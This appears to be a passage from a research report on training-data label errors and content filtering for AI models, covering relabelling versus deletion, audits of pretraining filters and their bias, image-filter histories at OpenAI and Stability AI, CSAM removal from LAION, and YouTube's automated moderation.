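In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. They showed each flagged example, or only a sample of them for two very large datasets, to five paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers could choose the original label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the original, the researchers counted the label as an error.

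On average, people confirmed 51% of the flags. The rate ranged from 15% for handwritten digits, where almost all the labels were already correct, to 90% for sound clips.

A confirmed error doesn't mean that the algorithm knew the right answer. The table breaks down the workers' decisions for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Flags checked | Original label right | Suggested label right | Both, neither or no majority |
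|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 46% | 26% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 45% | 13% | 42% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 27% | 30% | 43% |

The researchers didn't compare removal with correction, but these counts, which are available for nine of the datasets, allow it. If software had applied the suggested label to every flagged example that people checked, it would have fixed about 3,500 labels and replaced about 7,900 correct labels with wrong ones. Deleting the same examples would have introduced no wrong labels, but it would have lost the 7,900 correctly labeled examples. Human review could keep those, fix the 3,500, and delete or relabel the other 3,900 or so, for which the workers settled on neither the original nor the suggested label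 alone.

The film reviews are the closest to safety data, since each is labelled either positive or negative. For 552 of the 725 confirmed errors, the workers reached no majority for the opposite label, so even with only two labels, the opposite of a wrong label is not always right. Many reviews are presumably mixed, and some requests to a chatbot will likewise be neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe.

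Human correction wasn't perfect either. Northcutt and colleagues found a few cases in which all five workers agreed on a new label that was wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning picks out and the ones that people recognise.

Language models can also do the flagging. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), researchers had language models relabel test sets on whether a text is consistent with its source, and experts reviewed the labels the models disagreed with. The experts found a considerable number of wrong labels in every dataset. In one set of summaries, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the original labels, but the experts found an error rate of only 16.9%. The models must therefore have been wrong in most of the disagreements, and replacing every disputed label with theirs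 would have made that dataset worse.

### Spending a limited relabelling budget

If people can check only some of the flags, the order matters, as it does for any review queue. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank examples by a score that, for an example with one label, is

priority = −ln(*p*) − entropy,

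where *p* is the probability a model gives to the stated label. The first term is large when the label looks wrong. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, so the second term lowers the priority of examples that are hard to judge.

For example, suppose two photographs are labelled "cat", and the model gives that label a probability of 5% for each. For the first, it gives the other 95% to "lorry", so the priority is about 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. For the second, which shows a blurry animal, it divides the 95% evenly among five other animals, so the priority is about 3.0 − 1.7 = 1.3. The first photograph goes first because one more opinion will probably settle its label, while the second could still be in doubt after many opinions.

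When there are only two possible labels, the entropy depends only on *p*, and subtracting it doesn't change the order of the suspicious examples. This may be why Bernhardt and colleagues found that subtracting it made little difference on chest X-rays labelled for signs of pneumonia. A developer with "harmful" and "safe" labels would need some other sign of difficulty, such as disagreement among past annotators.

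The simulated relabelling in this study was fairly realistic because the simulated reviewers made the mistakes that people make. About 51 people had labelled each photograph, and the researchers drew new labels at random from those answers until one label had a majority. Correcting labels in order of priority was up to four times as effective as checking examples at random.

The researchers also trained classifiers on 5,000 photographs, 30% of them with wrong labels, and simulated relabelling for about a third of the set.

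| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30% wrong labels, no action | 64.1% |
| Suspicious examples ignored in training (co-teaching) | 66.5% |
| Relabelled, ranking by an ordinary model | 68.4% |
| Relabelled, ranking by a model pretrained on unlabelled photographs | 70.9% |
| All labels correct | 73.6% |

Co-teaching is a form of automatic removal in which two networks are trained together and each filters out examples with doubtful labels for the other. Relabelling performed better, but the comparison is rough because the methods didn't start from the same list of flagged photographs.

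Correction mattered much less when the final classifier had also been pretrained. It scored 78.7% with the wrong labels, 80.3% after relabelling and 80.7% with perfect labels. Language model developers nearly always fine-tune a pretrained model, so a moderate number of random labelling errors may harm their models less than older experiments suggest. This does not extend to errors that follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern.

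Bernhardt and colleagues recommend spending the relabelling budget on the evaluation data first. In one test, 40% of the evaluation labels were wrong, and two classifiers scored 45.9% and 46.5%. On correct labels they scored 69.9% and 65.8%, so the one that had seemed better was the worse of the two. Relabelling a fifth of the evaluation set was enough to rank them correctly. The same problem could affect any comparison of removal with correction, because a team that tests both on faulty labels might well choose the method that reproduces the faults.

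### Wrong labels in harmlessness data

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for wrong labels in 11 datasets for training harmless language models. They assumed that examples with very similar meanings should have the same true label. Their software, Docta, compares the labels given to such examples to estimate how often labels are wrong, then finds and corrects the suspect labels.

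It flagged 6.16% of the labels on average. The rates were 2% to 6% for seven kinds of label on public comments, such as "insult" and "threat", 4.5% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 7.0% for BeaverTails, and 12.4% and 15.1% for two sets of conversations from Anthropic. People had not fully verified these flags. If the flags were no more precise than those in the ten test sets, the true error rates could be well below these rates.

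Some of Docta's corrections are hard to dispute. In one, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, the chatbot answers that this can't be done legally, and Docta changes the label from "unsafe" to "safe". Other corrections depend on the developer's policy. When a user asks for insults aimed at French people and the chatbot lists some with a note that they are offensive, Docta changes "safe" to "unsafe". A developer who permits factual answers about slurs would want the original label. Software that follows the majority of similar examples can't determine which policy the developer intends.

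Zhu and colleagues report that correcting the labels by machine clearly improved classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, three language models of different generations. This supports machine correction over leaving the labels alone, but it doesn't show whether deleting the flagged examples would have worked as well, or how much better human labels would have been.

### Deleting or flipping preference pairs

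*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing removal with correction directly. The team trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. Reward models learn from preference pairs, and the team collected 40 million from public datasets.

The team began with a smaller set of about a million pairs. People labelled some of these carefully, and language models labelled the rest after seeing similar pairs with human labels. The team then trained reward models on the results and used them, along with more language model judgements, to check the remaining millions automatically. They kept about 26 million pairs and moved about 14 million that failed the checks into a discard pool.

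Liu and colleagues tried three ways of treating the failed pairs. When they kept everything in an early version with 16 million pairs, the 12 million additional unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small set they started from. Deleting the failed pairs led to steady gains as the dataset grew. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the failed pairs and putting them back led to further gains at every stage.

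The final models show the same effect. A reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8% on seven tests when trained on the surviving pairs, and 88.6% when the team added flipped pairs from the discard pool. Its score on a test of choosing the most harmless of several answers rose from 82.8% to 86.6%. Its score on the safety part of another test had little room to improve, and rose from 96.7% to 97.3%.

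So automatic correction beat automatic removal of the same flagged items, the opposite of what the ImageNet counts imply. Preference pairs are unusually well suited to flipping. If the stated preference is wrong, the reverse is right unless the answers are about equally good, whereas a mislabelled photograph could belong to any of 999 other classes. The checks also relied on careful human labels. But the team didn't have the budget to verify the flipped pairs, and they warn that some of the discarded preferences were probably fine.

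Liu and colleagues also had people and language models check the same random sample of unverified pairs, a smaller test than having people relabel the 14 million pairs, which nobody did. The team then trained a reward model on the pairs that each had approved. The score rose 2.3 points over the starting model when people did the checking and 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models did it alone. Showing the language models similar pairs with human labels added 0.9 points to their result. The team used language models available by mid-2025 and could not afford the strongest, so today's would probably do better.

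How people reviewed turned out to be as important as whether they did. In another test, the same annotators worked in three ways:

| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, language models and a full protocol | 3.2 points |

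The reviewers worked on a different set of pairs each time, and the variation between sets could by itself explain a difference of up to 0.6 points. A quick read without support therefore had no measurable benefit, as the cost rule would predict for reviewers who make many mistakes. A developer with a fixed budget is probably better off having people check a few thousand examples with proper tools than having them rush through tens of thousands.

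### Rewriting harmful text

Correcting unlabelled text means changing the words, because there is no label to flip. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) did this automatically for web text that its classifier had scored as unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, rewrote harmful passages to explain the risks and add context about why a statement is misleading or unsafe. The aim was for every sentence to be safe even when read in isolation. The resulting dataset has more than 100 billion tokens.

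In a kind of sample audit, people read examples from across the range of safety scores to find common problems, and the team used the findings to design the rewriting.

Rewriting works best when the harm lies in how a text treats its subject. A racist rant about immigration can become a passage about why people make such claims and why the claims are wrong, and the model still learns something about the debate. A protocol for growing a virus is harder to fix this way because the information itself is harmful. A version that keeps the steps is still dangerous, however many warnings it adds. If the steps are left out, the developer has deleted the important part anyway and written a new text about laboratory safety.

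Rewriting text takes a substantial but manageable amount of computation. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it generates, and six for each token in training. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. This is about 7% of the computation needed to train a model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, whereas the filters in that paper added less than 1%. Rewriting would take more than this estimate, because the model also has to process the original text.

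### Why keeping some toxic text can help

There is some evidence that developers should leave part of the toxic text in their training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained a series of models on data with increasing amounts of toxic text. The models trained on more of it produced more toxic output at first, but they were easier to detoxify with techniques that developers apply after pretraining.

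The models' internal representations of toxicity explain this result. Models trained on more toxic text recognised toxicity better, and their features for toxicity overlapped less with features for other things. Suppose a model was trained on so few insults that it represents them in much the same way as blunt criticism. A developer who suppresses the insults will then suppress the criticism too, whereas separate representations would let the developer suppress the insults without affecting the criticism.

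The benefit has a limit, since too much toxic text seemed to make the models harder to steer again. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* covers only toxicity and leaves open how much toxic text is best. The result also helps only if someone detoxifies the model after pretraining, and a developer who skipped that step would release a more toxic model.

In the experiments on biological threats, by contrast, removing text made the models much harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering affects facts and tendencies differently. This is plausible because a virologist's protocol contains facts that a model can't easily work out from the rest of the corpus. If the model never reads them, no prompt can extract them, and later safeguards have less to block.

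A rude tone needs no special knowledge. Any model that has learned ordinary English has the words and grammar for an insult, and a user can supply a few examples in the prompt. Removing toxic text therefore leaves most of the ability in place, while taking away the examples from which the model could have learned to recognise toxicity. The developer wants the model to be ignorant of the protocol, but to know what an insult is and avoid it. (The trouble with refusals after document filtering may be related, since a model that has never read about a subject has little basis for telling which questions belong to it.)

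In the cost rule, *H* for a toxic web page may then be close to zero or even negative, as long as the corpus doesn't contain too many such pages. The number of toxic pages the developer keeps matters more than which ones, so there is little point in having a person judge each one. Illegal material would still have to be removed, but software could keep a random share of the other flagged pages, and the developer could choose that share by training small models.

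### When a wrong correction does more damage than a deletion

Correction is cheaper if people check only what software has flagged. According to Zhu and colleagues, the company Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents for each judgement on its two million public comments. Having ten people answer all seven questions about every comment cost about $2 million. At the same price, having ten people recheck only the labels Docta flagged would cost about $87,000. But these are quick judgements on short comments, and the Skywork results suggest that quick judgements may not be worth much.

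Whether to correct at all depends on how often the new label is right. With *V* and *H* as in the cost rule and deletion as the baseline, a new label that is right with probability *q* is worth

*qV* − (1 − *q*)*H*,

which is better than deletion only if *q* is above *H*/(*V* + *H*). When *H* and *V* are equal, the new label has to be right more than half the time. If a wrong label does three times as much damage as a right one does good, which is about what the satellite data implied, it has to be right more than 75% of the time. The labels that confident learning suggested for ImageNet were right for 26% of the flags, so deletion would have been the better choice there unless wrong labels did very little harm.

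Small differences in accuracy can matter a lot near that limit. If *V* is 1 and *H* is 3, software that is right 80% of the time gains 0.2 per example, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time gains 0.6. The reviewer is then worth using if a review costs less than the difference of 0.4, which is 40% of the value of a good example.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but a mistake that software repeats is worse than random ones. Suppose a safety dataset contains 200 requests for drugs in an unfamiliar slang, correctly labelled "harmful", and the software judges them by their nearest neighbours, which are harmless requests about cooking. If the developer deletes the 200 examples, the classifier learns nothing about the slang and may or may not catch it later. If the software changes all 200 labels to "safe", the classifier learns to treat requests in that slang as safe.

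Such an error is also hard to find afterwards. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that models which clean their own training labels can add new errors and then confirm them. After the change, the labels on the 200 requests match each other and those of their neighbours, so the next automatic check is unlikely to flag them. Deleting the requests would leave later checks unaffected.

A developer can limit this damage by storing the original label next to the new one and having people read a sample of the changes, grouped by kind. Someone who knew the slang would notice the problem after reading only a few of the 200 requests.

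## Audits of real training-data filters and developers' own accounts

Training experiments show how a filter affects a model, but not whether its individual decisions were right. Someone has to read the flagged data to judge that. Outside researchers have done this for a few filters with public rules, and some developers have described how they set and later changed their own filters.

### Two readers and 500 sentences

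Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters:

- a list of sexual words that Google researchers used to clean C4, a large public web corpus
- a list of slurs, drawn from a database called Hatebase
- a small toxicity classifier from the published recipe for Dolma, another public corpus
- HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities that Reddit had banned for abuse

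They also ran three guardrail models, which developers use to screen chatbot conversations: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which was developed as part of a safety benchmark. They tested the filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region of origin, and 72,659 of these sentences were flagged by at least one filter.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also note what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

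If only 11.5% of flagged sentences deserve removal, deleting them all is better than keeping them all only if keeping a harmful sentence does at least about eight times as much damage as losing a good one. Instructions for growing a virus probably do that much damage, but the rude and sexual text that these four filters target may well not, since a moderate amount of toxic text can even make a model easier to detoxify.

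The students wanted to keep a sentence about a Black woman who sang frankly about sex in the early 1970s, and another about a story's characters, including a drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The Dolma classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin. The most common reason for keeping a sentence was its practical information (76 sentences), followed by its political viewpoint (54).

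All four filters also missed an advertisement for cannabis sweets and one for sex shows by webcam. Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on another 257,210 sentences from the same documents, none of which had set off a filter, and each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. About two thirds of Llama Guard's labels concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the filters were not built to detect. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences under "representation and toxicity", which three of the four filters are meant to detect. Many of these are probably not real misses, because the students rarely agreed with the guardrails.

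### How far to trust the 88.5%

The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both wanted to keep most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. These figures imply that both students wanted to remove only about 40% of the sentences that at least one of them wanted to remove.

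The students' standards are debatable too. Stranisci and colleagues quote two similar advertisements for escorts. The students recommended keeping one, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, and removing the other as racial objectification. A developer worried about trafficking would presumably want to remove both.

The sample also over-represents sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Sentences that every system flagged are presumably the worst, so the share worth keeping among all flagged text is probably lower than 88.5%. The students had to decide about each document after seeing only one sentence. A harmless sentence can come from an otherwise pornographic page, and many filters remove whole pages.

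Stranisci and colleagues call the annotation a first pass. They consider two annotators enough to show that people and filters disagree systematically, but too few to capture how judgements vary between cultures and groups. That seems right, and a developer shouldn't use 88.5% as the false-alarm rate of any particular filter.

### Which groups lose text

The audit also compared how often each system flagged sentences about different groups. The table gives some of the rates, in percent.

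| Sentences mentioning | Sexual-word list | Slur list | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 56.5 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 98.7 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 37.9 |

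These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The first column therefore shows that when a filter flags a sentence about transgender people, the sexual-word list is usually responsible, but not what share of all sentences about transgender people the list would remove. The guardrail columns are more informative because the guardrails weren't used to select the sentences, but they too cover only flagged text.

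The figures for Central America are so extreme that they may come from a few websites repeating nearly the same text. The significance tests for these rates treat each sentence as independent, so they don't rule this out.

An earlier study, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), measured the share of mentions of people that filtering removes. It used about 128,000 mentions of real people in each of five samples from Common Crawl, and took each person's gender and origin from Wikidata, a public database. The sexual-word list removed 2.3% of the mentions of Western men and 4.2% of those of Western women. For people from post-colonial countries and minorities, the figures were 1.6% for men and 3.0% for women. In both groups, the list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, but it kept more than 95% of the mentions of women.

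Part of this gap reflects what is on the web. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which is not among the five most common for Western women in the samples overall. The developer may want those mentions removed. A reviewer would need to read the other removed mentions, such as those of film actors and singers, to count the sentences removed by mistake.

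Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested two classifiers that score text for quality rather than harm. The stricter one removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those the harm filters had flagged. Developers therefore can't assume that strict quality filtering also deals with toxicity.

### Thirty million documents missing from C4

Filtering does more damage when one word removes a whole document. The developers of C4 used the sexual-word list this way. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without that step to see what it had removed.

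The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it cut the number of tokens from 198 billion to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. A rule that removes a document for a single bad word would be expected to have this effect, because a long document such as a novel or a court judgment has more chances to contain one than a product page does.

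Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the removed documents and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The remaining 69% may not all be harmless, because the software grouped them by topic and nobody read each one for hate speech or abuse.

The list removed some kinds of English much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets from places with known census data. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model built for tweets may well misjudge long web pages, but such errors are unlikely to explain the whole of a gap this wide.

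An ordinary sample audit would have missed the list's deletion of documents in African American English. About 256,000 such documents remained in the finished corpus, or 0.07% of it, which means that the list had deleted roughly 185,000. Those made up 0.6% of the 30 million deleted documents, so a random sample of 400 deletions would contain two or three.

The researchers also read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned the words "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. So they found most of these documents offensive or sexual, whereas the students in the 2026 audit wanted to keep nearly nine sentences in ten. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Dodge and colleagues judged whether whole documents were offensive, while the students saw single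 sentences and weighed the harm of removing them. Before having people audit a filter, a developer should decide how much text they will see and what they will be asked to judge, because these choices can apparently change whether they find the filter mostly right or mostly wrong.

Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to filter web corpora at all. For some subjects, that advice goes further than their evidence supports. The blocklist for biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* worked well as a low-compute first step before a classifier, and it flagged a document only if it contained at least two blocked terms.

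### OpenAI's image filter and its side effects

In 2022 OpenAI described how it had filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, an early image generator. People labelled examples, but software made the decisions:

1. The team wrote down what counted as violent or sexual and collected a few hundred examples of images that did and images that didn't.
2. They trained a classifier, set its threshold so that it caught nearly every harmful image along with many harmless ones, and had people label what it flagged. This reduced false alarms in the next version.
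3. They trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data to find harmful images that the classifier tended to miss. They then searched the unlabelled data for similar pictures and had people label those too.
4. They ran the final classifier over the whole dataset, with a threshold that favoured recall, and deleted what it flagged.

OpenAI's filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images did not break the company's content policy. OpenAI accepted this because a developer can always teach a model something new later, while making it forget is much harder. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar choice. The developers blocked whole websites by rule, using thresholds they adjusted by hand, and they acknowledge that their blocklist includes many harmless sites.

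Losing 5% of the images probably did little harm on average. OpenAI also removed almost a quarter of the dataset as near-duplicates, and people who compared the results slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller set.

However, OpenAI's filters affected data about women more than data about men. When asked for pictures of "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, while a model trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI then checked the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased.

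#### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI gave more weight to similar pictures that remained, rather than having people put back the wrongly deleted ones. For example, if a filter removes 75% of the dog pictures in a dataset and 50% of the cat pictures, the developer can restore the balance by counting each remaining dog picture twice.

OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If the classifier gives an 80% chance of "unfiltered", pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, because a stronger one might have learned the filter's own rule instead of recognising the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made less common.

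After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. The procedure is automatic and costs far less than human review. A developer could do the same for C4 by counting each surviving document in African American English about 1.6 times, which would offset the difference in removal rates.

But reweighting can only give more weight to examples the filter kept. The pictures of women that pass a filter for sexual content probably differ from the harmless ones it deleted. If the filter deleted every photograph of breastfeeding, for example, reweighting can't restore the subject. Reweighting corrects the proportions between large groups but doesn't help with a rare example that has nothing similar in the dataset. Human review seems most useful for these rare examples.

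#### A looser filter for DALL·E 3

For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst kinds, such as graphic sexual images and hateful images, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The change gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against producing pictures of women.

The system card also describes how OpenAI used human checks on a sample of images to guide automatic relabelling. OpenAI was training a separate classifier to catch sexual images in DALL·E 3's output, and had labelled the training pictures by whether the user's prompt looked unsafe. Many labels were wrong because an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture. Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI scored them all with a Microsoft image-checking service, had people verify 1,024 from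 across the range of scores, and used the results to choose a threshold for relabelling the rest.

After this cleaning, the classifier's false-alarm rate on one test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. On images from an early trial of DALL·E 3, the share of sexual images it caught rose from 83.0% to 89.8%. OpenAI doesn't report results for deleting the doubtful pictures instead, but the gains are large for about a thousand human judgements.

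### Stable Diffusion's two thresholds

Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had to loosen a filter within weeks of releasing version 2.0. It had filtered the training images by a classifier's score, with a threshold of 0.1. Hugging Face's copy of the *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* describes this threshold as conservative.

The filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. After complaints, the company raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the model further on the larger dataset. It reported that version 2.1 rendered human anatomy and hands much better. For the smaller of the two main models, the additional training took 220,000 steps on top of the original 1.4 million.

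This supports OpenAI's argument that a developer can restore data it has removed. But it was possible only because the deleted pictures were still available and millions of people know what a hand should look like. If a filter removed most of what a model could learn about a rare disease, users might not notice for years.

The change from 0.1 to 0.98 was also crude. Stability AI has published no figures on how many pictures between the two thresholds were sexual. Checking a few hundred of them across the range of scores before training the first version could have shown where harmless pictures of people gave way to pornography.

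The company used such a strict filter because the model could combine what it learned from separate pictures. Fortune (2022) reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users it had to prevent the model from generating either children or pornography, because a model able to do both would be a disaster. Neither an ordinary photograph of a child nor an ordinary photograph of a naked adult is dangerous by itself, so a reviewer judging them one at a time could approve every picture and still leave the developer with a dangerous dataset. The developer has to decide what to exclude for the whole corpus, and software can then carry out that decision.

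### Images that reviewers may not view

For child sexual abuse material, the law limits who can review a flag. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for such material in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to images that Stability AI used in part to train Stable Diffusion. Most US institutions, including Thiel's team at Stanford, cannot legally view abuse images to verify them, according to a news story republished by the AI Incident Database.

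The team therefore worked with software and outside partners. It used cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, and perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which also match resized or slightly altered copies. Hashes can find only images that somebody has already identified, so the team also used classifiers and searched for pictures similar to known ones.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers never looked at the abuse images. They reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. The search found many hundreds of known abuse images and new candidates that outside bodies verified. The human reviewers were a small number of specialists whom the developer doesn't employ.

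LAION did the same when it cleaned the dataset. According to The Decoder, the 2,236 links it removed included the 1,008 in Stanford's report. LAION removed fewer than one link in two million, so even if every match had been wrong, the removals would not have made any model noticeably worse. For the training data alone, there was nothing to gain from checking a match before removing it.

Correcting a public dataset after release is much less effective than filtering it beforehand. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images on their computer unless they took extraordinary precautions. LAION can publish a cleaner list of links, but it has no control over copies people have already downloaded.

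### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's scan flagged about 250 harmless files for each abuse image, which mattered little for the training data but much more for the reports to NCMEC. Even the correct reports were of little use. In January 2026, an NCMEC official complained that Amazon had given almost no information on where the images came from, so nobody could trace them, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company didn't have such data because of how it had obtained the images. But by April, Amazon had identified the web addresses of confirmed images "where available" and passed them on. The human review also made the true reports more useful, because it is feasible to find the sources of 4,376 images but not of a million.

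The false reports also distorted public statistics. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's scan. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* criticises newspapers for presenting an earlier half-year figure of 485,000 reports as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, when most of the reports concerned old photographs found in training data.

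In Amazon's photo-storage service, people verify each match, according to the company's transparency report for 2025, which lists 21,437 reported images from 3,069 accounts. A wrong match there would accuse a customer. Amazon at first left matches in web-crawled data unchecked, perhaps because an error there seemed to concern nobody in particular, but this overlooked the people who had to read the reports.

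### What reviewers have to look at

Looking at abuse images or reading descriptions of torture will do lasting harm to some reviewers. In the cost rule, *c* should include that harm as well as the hourly wage, which strengthens the case for removing the most disturbing material without review.

OpenAI partly addressed the problem for DALL·E 2. The threshold in its labelling stage was so low that most of the pictures people labelled were harmless, and OpenAI mentions less exposure to harmful images as an advantage. Amazon's reviewers must have seen an even larger share of harmless files, since only about one in 250 was a confirmed abuse image. At five seconds a file, the whole review would have taken about 1,500 hours.

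If a more precise filter catches the same abuse images with fewer false alarms, reviewers finish sooner but still see every one of those images, now in quicker succession. To reduce their total exposure, a developer has to leave some flags unreviewed. It can delete every match from the training data without anyone viewing it and ask people to look only at the matches it intends to report. It may also be able to skip review of exact copies of images that a specialist has already confirmed.

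Text is usually less shocking than pictures, but reading it can still be unpleasant. The students in the 2026 audit read sexual and racist sentences as part of an internship. A senior researcher supervised them closely, and the team asked an ethics committee at one author's institution for authorisation. Such supervision is easy to arrange for two people and 500 sentences, but it would take far more work for the thousands of person-years that full review of a pretraining corpus could require.

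### What developers publish

Few developers give enough detail for outsiders to repeat any of these audits. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and related papers on language models, the latest from about the end of 2024. They list ten models whose reports don't mention filtering for harm, among them DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. (Some of the ten, such as Alpaca, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining corpus to filter.)

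Only three models are listed under human involvement. Volunteers helped choose which websites to crawl for BLOOM, and paid workers wrote prompts for a set of questions and answers labelled for harm for LaMDA, but neither task involved reviewing flagged documents.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that descriptions of filtering had become vaguer over time. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and little else. Dolma is an exception, since its makers published their filters and tested the toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

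More recent disclosures vary in detail. Anthropic's 2025 filtering study compares six methods and gives test results, but not the share of documents removed. In the article on Amazon's reports, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all say they scan training data for child abuse material. Google and OpenAI say they have reported some, and Anthropic says it has had nothing to report. None of the four gave a false-alarm rate. NCMEC's figures for 2025 include more than 12,000 reports of material in training data besides Amazon's, far more than the "handful" one of its officials had mentioned in January.

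Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* is longer and more detailed, with about a dozen pages on pretraining data and about forty on safety, including tests by outside firms. The company reports that the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The second figure is valuable because it shows how much useful behaviour the safeguards block.

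Developers could publish the same two numbers for a pretraining filter: the share of harmful documents it catches and the share of harmless ones it deletes. They could also report how many documents people read to estimate these shares, how often the readers agreed, and how the results differ by language and dialect. Most of this would take little extra work, since a developer who audits a filter properly already has the figures.

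## What content moderation shows about automatic removal

Social media platforms also have to decide whether to remove flagged posts automatically or have a person judge them. They have been doing this for longer than AI developers have, and their mistakes are better documented, because people notice when a platform deletes their posts and can complain. The author of a web page never learns that a developer has deleted it from a training corpus.

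### YouTube without its reviewers

At YouTube, software normally flags suspicious videos and people decide whether to remove them. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home in 2020, the company let software remove more videos by itself instead of removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to check. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that YouTube made this choice knowing that some harmless videos would be removed too, and that it deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

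The table compares the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly before the change, with the second quarter. Most of the counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
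| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

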